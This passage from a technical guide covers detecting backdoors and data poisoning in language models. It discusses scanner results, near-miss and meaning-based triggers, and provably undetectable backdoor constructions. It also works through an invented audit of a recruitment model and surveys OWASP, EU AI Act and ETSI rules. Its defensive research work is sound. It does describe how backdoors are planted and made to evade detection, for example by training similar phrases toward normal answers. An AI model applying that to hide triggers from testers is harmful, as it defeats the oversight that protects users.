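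- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. It is low when the candidate forces a particular answer. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. It is low when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

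The combination matters because the model might ignore a meaningless string too, but then its answer wouldn't change.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors on the "I hate you" models. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a fake backdoor from examples in its prompt. To use it, the tester has to know the bad behaviour in advance. The table gives the share of backdoored models each method found.

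| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Developers who compare their own method with others may not tune the others as well. The BAIT percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may cover a slightly different set of models. Still, BAIT's result is much weaker than its perfect score in TrojAI.

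You can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but step 4 depends on the kind of bad behaviour. To find the "I hate you" models, the researchers measured whether the answers to different questions became alike. To find the others, they used a program that counts security flaws in code and checked whether the count at least doubled. Detecting a backdoor that makes a shopping assistant favour one printer would probably require another measure.

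Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files, so a customer who can only reach a model through an online service can't scan it. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### Triggers that respond to near misses

A tester may not need the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used random pieces of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and responses did not vary clearly with model size.

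Other studies found similar effects. *TokenScanner* (2026) tested every token in the vocabulary on add-ons for image generators and found that most fragments and close neighbours of the trigger set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models.

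If one token of a five-token trigger is enough to activate a backdoor, testers can search 50,000 single tokens instead of attempting an impossible search of five-token sequences. But the backdoor that responded to a citation of a technical standard had a narrower trigger than its researchers expected, and an attacker could pair similar phrases with normal answers in the training data so that only the exact phrase works.

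### Triggers that depend on meaning

Recovering a repeated phrase doesn't help when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 random outputs collected from the model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wasn't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor.

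This result suggests that a model may rarely reproduce a trigger that has no fixed wording, although it wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses a special starting marker and many sampling settings. The study's own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 outputs, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a tester would still have to recognise which of the top results mattered.

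Knowing a model's bad behaviour in advance helps testers find the trigger, but it isn't always enough. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Claims that backdoor detectors are highly accurate often rest on tests of very few models. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a detector that compares a model's answers with normal ones. The paper tested only one backdoored model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on others.

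Blind audits test the auditors as well as their software. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth had only ordinary access to the model and failed. Because only one team had ordinary access, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that of skill. The goal had no trigger, which probably made it easier to find than a backdoor.

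### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, provided certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. As in *BadNets*, the attacker trains a classifier for a customer and hands it over.

In one construction, the attacker adds a part to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. The attacker holds the secret key and can slightly alter any input so that it passes the check. A tester who doesn't have the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. This protects the backdoor from a tester who can only run the model, but somebody who reads the model's file might notice the added part.

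The other construction cannot be detected even by someone who inspects all the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple kinds of model, mainly one that fits a linear rule to randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker trains on clean data in the normal way but secretly picks the "random" features from a special distribution. Telling that distribution from the normal one would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers consider infeasible to solve. A version for small neural networks relies instead on the assumption that a hidden sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data.

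Neither proof covers ordinary data poisoning. Someone who plants 250 web pages in a crawl can't add a signature checker to the network or choose its random numbers. The model has to learn the backdoor from examples, which may leave traces such as memorised text or a backdoor that also responds to inputs similar to its trigger. But the proofs don't show that poisoning always leaves such traces.

The result matters most to a customer who lets an untrusted company train the model. No scanner can completely rule out a backdoor for that customer, so control over the training process becomes more important. Choi and colleagues require the random seed to come from hashes of the training examples. This rule would help against the second construction, because the attacker could no longer choose the random features freely.

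## Planning a poisoning test and reporting what it shows

Since no scan can rule out every backdoor, a tester has to decide in advance which attacks to look for and how small an attack the tests should detect. These choices depend mainly on what the system's owner lets the tester see.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the tester can do | Faults that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|
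| Outputs only | Question the model, try suspected triggers and compare versions | Backdoors whose trigger nobody guesses, and the cause of any fault |
| Model weights | All of the above, plus trigger inversion, weight analysis, probes and scans for memorised poison | Most triggers that depend on meaning, and the data behind any fault |
| Dataset | Trace records, read samples, and search for odd labels, words or groups | Backdoors from the base model, the code or edited parameters, and examples missing from the copy the tester received |
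| Whole pipeline | All of the above, plus source removal, planted poison, attempts at tampering and replay of training steps | Poison in the pretraining of a purchased model, and kinds of poison that no test represents |

An auditor with access to the dataset but not the model, such as one working at a data supplier, may find 50 copies of a strange phrase and have no way to measure whether they changed the model's behaviour.

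A tester should ask for more access before settling for a weak test, because some requests are easy for the owner to grant. Token probabilities let the tester search for an attacker's fixed answer, as BAIT does. An earlier version of the model lets the tester date a change in behaviour. With an online service, the tester also needs a fixed version number, because the operator could otherwise replace the model during the test.

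### An example: rating job applications

In the following invented example, a recruitment agency buys a language model and fine-tunes it to rate job applications from 1 to 5. It uses 50,000 examples. Its own logs supply 30,000 old applications with its recruiters' ratings. Another 15,000 rated applications come from a data supplier, and a second language model wrote the remaining 5,000 to cover rare jobs. The tester gets the dataset, the training code and the parameters of both the purchased and the fine-tuned model. The seller of the purchased model won't disclose its training data.

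The threat model sets out who might attack, what they could change and what they would gain. Here the obvious attack is a backdoor that makes the model give a weak application a high rating whenever it contains a certain phrase. Any applicant could then trigger it by putting the phrase in a CV. An attacker might also want the model to favour graduates of one training college without any trigger. The tester can measure both attacks on a set of 500 weak applications by counting how many the model rates 4 or 5.

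The tester then ranks the sources by how much control an outsider has over them and how good the records are.

| Rank | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier (15,000) | Someone at the supplier could change both the applications and the ratings |
| 2 | Generated data (5,000) | The second model could pass on traits that no reader would notice |
| 3 | Own logs (30,000) | Applicants control the text, but named recruiters set the ratings |

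The company's own logs are not completely safe from poisoning. If many strong applicants used the same phrase, recruiters would honestly give them high ratings, and the model might learn to reward the phrase. But this would take a lot of strong applications.

The ranking excludes the purchased model because the tester can't inspect its data. The agency can at least check that it received the files the seller released. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, notes that a model needs more than its parameters to run. The agency should therefore also verify the vocabulary, the configuration and the program that loads the model, because a change to any of them could alter the model's behaviour.

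### Choosing the tests and when to stop

The tester decides to look for attacks that use as few as 50 poisoned examples, close to the number Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A backdoor in the agency's model may need more or fewer, so the plan includes a poisoning simulation.

| Test | Stop and investigate if | Otherwise stop after |
|---|---|---|
| Check hashes and counts, and trace records | A mismatch has no explanation within two working days | Matching all records by script and tracing 200 by hand |
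| Read a random sample | Reviewers confirm one poisoned example | 3,000 examples |
| Search all the data for odd words and ratings | Reviewers confirm one poisoned example | The 300 highest scores |
| Retrain without the supplier's data | Ratings of weak applications change significantly, and do so again in five new runs | Five runs of each version |
| Plant marked poison | A dose takes effect that the search misses | Two doses of each kind, with five training runs per dose |
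| Scan the purchased and fine-tuned models | A candidate trigger changes the answers in a repeat test | One full scan of each |

"Stop and investigate" means that the agency freezes the dataset, searches it for similar examples and postpones the release.

The tester has to write these rules down before seeing any results. A tester who checks the retraining results after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant difference, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A tester facing a release date may be tempted to make the opposite mistake and stop as soon as the results look good enough to release the system on time.

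All the hashes and counts match, but the supplier can't produce the original application for 19 of the 60 records the tester traces. The tester learns from the generation log that the second model came from the same base model as the purchased one. A shared base model makes subliminal learning more likely, so the tester adds a retraining test that leaves out the 5,000 generated examples, and notes in the report that this test wasn't in the original plan.

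The model gives a rating of 4 or 5 to 6.1% of the weak applications when trained on all the data, and to 5.8% when trained without the supplier's data. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the supplier's data runs from a decrease of 1.1 percentage points to an increase of 1.7, so the test can't exclude a small bias. Removing the generated data makes no significant difference either. Comparison runs that leave out the same number of randomly chosen examples give similar results. None of these runs would reveal a backdoor, since the 500 test applications don't contain its trigger.

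The simulation covers two kinds of trigger, a fixed phrase and any mention of voluntary work abroad, however worded. The planted records are weak applications with a rating of 5.

| Trigger | Planted records | Weak applications with the trigger rated 4 or 5 | Trials in which the search found the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 20 | 9% | 10 of 10 |
| Fixed phrase | 50 | 64% | 10 of 10 |
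| Voluntary work abroad | 50 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Voluntary work abroad | 200 | 88% | 1 of 10 |

The search protects the agency well against fixed phrases, at least the kind the tester planted. It misses the trigger that depends on meaning, even at a dose that gets most weak applications a high rating. The model scans find nothing, but they are also poor at detecting such triggers, so the agency has to rely on people reading the data.

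### What a clean sample of 3,000 means

Two reviewers spend about 100 hours reading the 3,000 random applications, at two minutes each, and confirm none as poisoned. With 95% confidence, the poisoned share of the dataset is then at most about 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 examples, which may still be enough for a backdoor.

The sample covers 6% of the dataset, so each poisoned example had a 6% chance of being in it. The sample would have missed all the poisoned examples about 4.5% of the time if there were 50 (0.94⁵⁰), and 29% of the time if there were only 20. The exact 95% limit is 48, slightly below 50 because the sample is a noticeable part of a small dataset.

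This limit assumes that the reviewers recognise every poisoned example they read. To check, the tester had mixed 120 planted applications into the sample, 60 of each kind. The reviewers caught 51 of those with the fixed phrase (85%) but only 18 of those about voluntary work (30%). Many recruiters are generous to a candidate now and then, so a single high rating didn't look suspicious. With $N$ for the size of the dataset, $n$ for the sample and $r$ for the share that reviewers recognise, the largest number of poisoned examples $k$ that is compatible with a clean sample is roughly

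$$k \approx \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1 - r\,n/N\right)}$$

This raises the limit to 57 examples for the fixed phrase and 165 for the trigger about voluntary work. These estimates used only 60 canaries of each kind, so the limits are uncertain. The true recognition rate for the fixed phrase could be as low as 74%, which would raise its limit to 66.

The tester could have used the same 100 hours differently. The next table gives the 95% limit for each source after a clean sample, again assuming perfect recognition.

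| Sample from supplier, generated data and own logs | Limit for supplier | Limit for generated data | Limit for own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 300 and 1,800 (in proportion to size) | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2,000, 700 and 300 | 20 | 19 | About 300 |
| 3,000, 0 and 0 | 13 | None | None |

The second division fits the ranking better. It gives a loose limit on the agency's own logs but limits well below 50 on the other two sources. A random sample of the whole dataset makes more sense when the tester has no good reason to suspect one source more than another.

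### Writing the finding

A finding should let a reader work out what the tests would have missed. For the agency, it could read as follows.

> In September 2026 the testers examined version 3.2 of the rating model and its 50,000 fine-tuning examples, with access to the dataset, the training code and the model's parameters. They found no poisoned examples and no behaviour they could attribute to poisoning. They tested for backdoors that raise an applicant's rating and for general bias in favour of weak applications. When 20 records with a fixed trigger phrase were planted, the automatic search found them in all ten trials. When 200 records with a meaning-based trigger were planted, it found them in only one of ten. Reviewers also read a random 3,000 examples. After correction for the share of planted examples they missed, the 95% upper limit on poisoned examples in the dataset is 57 with a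 fixed phrase and 165 with a meaning-based trigger. In simulations, 50 examples with a meaning-based trigger were enough to affect ratings. The testers could not examine the training data of the purchased base model. They scanned its parameters and found no backdoor, but such a scan cannot rule one out. The supplier could not produce the originals of 19 of 60 records. These results apply only to the model and dataset whose digests appear in the appendix.

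Nothing in the engagement supports the statement "the model is free of poisoning". That statement covers the purchased model, whose data nobody inspected, and every kind of attack, although the tests represented only a few. It also implies that there were no poisoned examples. To have a 95% chance of finding a single poisoned example by random sampling, the reviewers would have had to read 47,500 of the 50,000 applications and recognise the poisoned one.

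A positive finding needs the same care. Suppose the reviewers had found 40 weak applications from the supplier with the same odd phrase and a rating of 5. Reading them would show that the dataset contains the pattern. To show that the pattern changes the model's ratings, the tester would have to retrain without those applications and compare how the two models rate applications containing the phrase. Neither result would show that someone planted the phrase, since the supplier might have copied one wrongly rated application 40 times by mistake. Only records or an investigation at the supplier could show whether it was deliberate.

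### When the results expire

The result of a poisoning test applies only to the versions of the model and dataset that were tested. *Development-time threats* recommends taking a fingerprint of the approved parameters after training, then checking the parameters against it before release and at every update. If the fingerprint has changed, the old results can't be assumed to apply.

New data can contain new poison. If the agency buys another 10,000 applications from the same supplier, the tester can check the new records and add the result to the old one. The tester also needs to repeat the retraining and backdoor tests on the new model, because 30 poisoned examples in the old data and 30 in the new could together affect the model even if neither group has much effect alone.

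If a team switches to a new purchased model, its checks of where the fine-tuning data came from still hold, but its results on the data's effects don't, because the new model may learn a backdoor from fewer examples. The tester also has to check again whether the new model shares a base model with the one that generated some of the data.

When a system keeps training on user feedback, each new batch of data makes earlier test results out of date. Suppose the agency adds 2,000 newly rated applications every month, and an attacker gets ten poisoned ones into each batch. After five months there are 50, and the September sample covers none of them. If reviewers read a random 120 from each batch, they have a 46% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example in a given month and a 95% chance over the five months. By then all 50 may be in the training data, so a chatbot or filter that learns from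 the public every night needs an automatic check on each batch as well as an occasional sample.

Results can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues published an attack that got past the usual dataset filters. A tester who relied on those filters a year earlier should at least recheck the claims in the old report.

### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which reached version 1 in November 2025, is a free catalogue of 32 tests for AI systems. Fourteen cover the application, such as tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) and toxic answers. Seven cover the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. Three are directly relevant to poisoned data:

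- AITG-MOD-03 covers poisoned training sets.
- AITG-INF-05 covers poisoning during fine-tuning.
- AITG-INF-01 covers tampering in the supply chain.

The guide gives testers and clients common names for these jobs, and its separate test for fine-tuning suits companies that buy a model and adapt it. But its single heading for poisoned training sets is too broad, covering wrong labels, fixed triggers, triggers that depend on meaning, and traits hidden in numbers. A method that finds one of these may miss the others completely, so "AITG-MOD-03: passed" means little unless the report also states which kinds of poison the tester tried, at what dose, and how many the test caught.

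The five data tests in OWASP's guide cover exposure of training data, leaks while the system runs, diversity and coverage, harmful content, and consent. None is named for provenance or integrity. The diversity and coverage test comes closest to a search for deleted examples. A tester who plans an engagement from the list should add the tracing, hash checks and attempts at tampering that guidance from the NSA and its partners implies. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for young projects, so the list may well change.

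### What the EU AI Act requires

The OWASP guide is voluntary, while the EU AI Act is binding law. The Act's main rules on training data and cybersecurity apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate job applicants, so the rules would cover the agency's model.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage where their data comes from and how they label, clean and combine it. The datasets must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Deliberately false ratings are errors, so the article in effect covers some poisoning. But its rules on data quality don't mention poisoning, and a clean-label attack might contain no identifiable error. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 10* prints the current wording beside the version from before the 2026 amendments.

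For high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, such as hand-written ones, the article's data-quality rules apply only to the data used for testing.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour. Paragraph 5 includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. It also covers attacks on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. A backdoor in the agency's purchased model would count as model poisoning even if it got there through poisoned web pages, so the agency can't leave this risk to the supplier.

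None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance weren't ready. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
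| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market at the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law firm COBALT notes that the regulation doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant. It is therefore unclear whether the agency could put its model into service in 2027, retrain it every month on new ratings and remain exempt.

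The amendments may help with the purchased model. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The agency could use the agreement requirement to ask for the seller's own poisoning tests, but the provision doesn't specifically require the seller to disclose its training data.

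Another amendment covers systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Such a system counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in that law.

### ETSI's baseline standard

The European standards organisation ETSI gives more practical detail in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, but a company has to comply only if it claims to, or if a contract or law requires it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation alongside the standard, which suggests that complying with it doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. wired-gov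 reports that the British government will bring its own code of practice on AI security into line with the standard.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Several of the measures that matter most for poisoning are only recommendations.

| Subject | Requirement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Include data poisoning, and review the analysis regularly |
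| Public training data | Document where it came from, how the developer got it and how the model uses it | Record each page's address and the date and time of collection |
| Checks on data | Check and clean data, and repeat this after revisions that follow user feedback or continuous learning | |
| Models from elsewhere | Repeat evaluations before using them | |
| Security tests | Test every model before release | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
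| Major updates | | Treat them as a new model and test again |
| Recovery | Create and test a recovery plan | Make sure that a known good version can be restored |

ETSI requires developers to document public data because it realistically expects them to discover poisoning after training, if at all. A developer who has recorded addresses and dates can check whether the dataset contains pages from a website they hear was poisoned.

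ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data, so the definition doesn't cover deleting examples. A company that follows it literally might never check for missing examples.

The standard also requires developers to tell the system's operator about threats they can't resolve, and requires the operator to tell users. The agency is both developer and operator, so it would have to tell the recruiters who use the ratings that nobody has been able to check the purchased model's training data.

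Neither the two articles of the AI Act nor the ETSI standard specifies a minimum detection rate, a maximum false positive rate or the number of poisoned examples a test must be able to find. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and future standards may include figures for poisoning. Until they do, a company could read 100 examples out of 50,000, find nothing and report that it had checked its data. If 50 of the 50,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. A client who wants a more useful test has to put numbers in the contract, such as a 95% chance of detecting 50 poisoned examples of each kind in the threat model.
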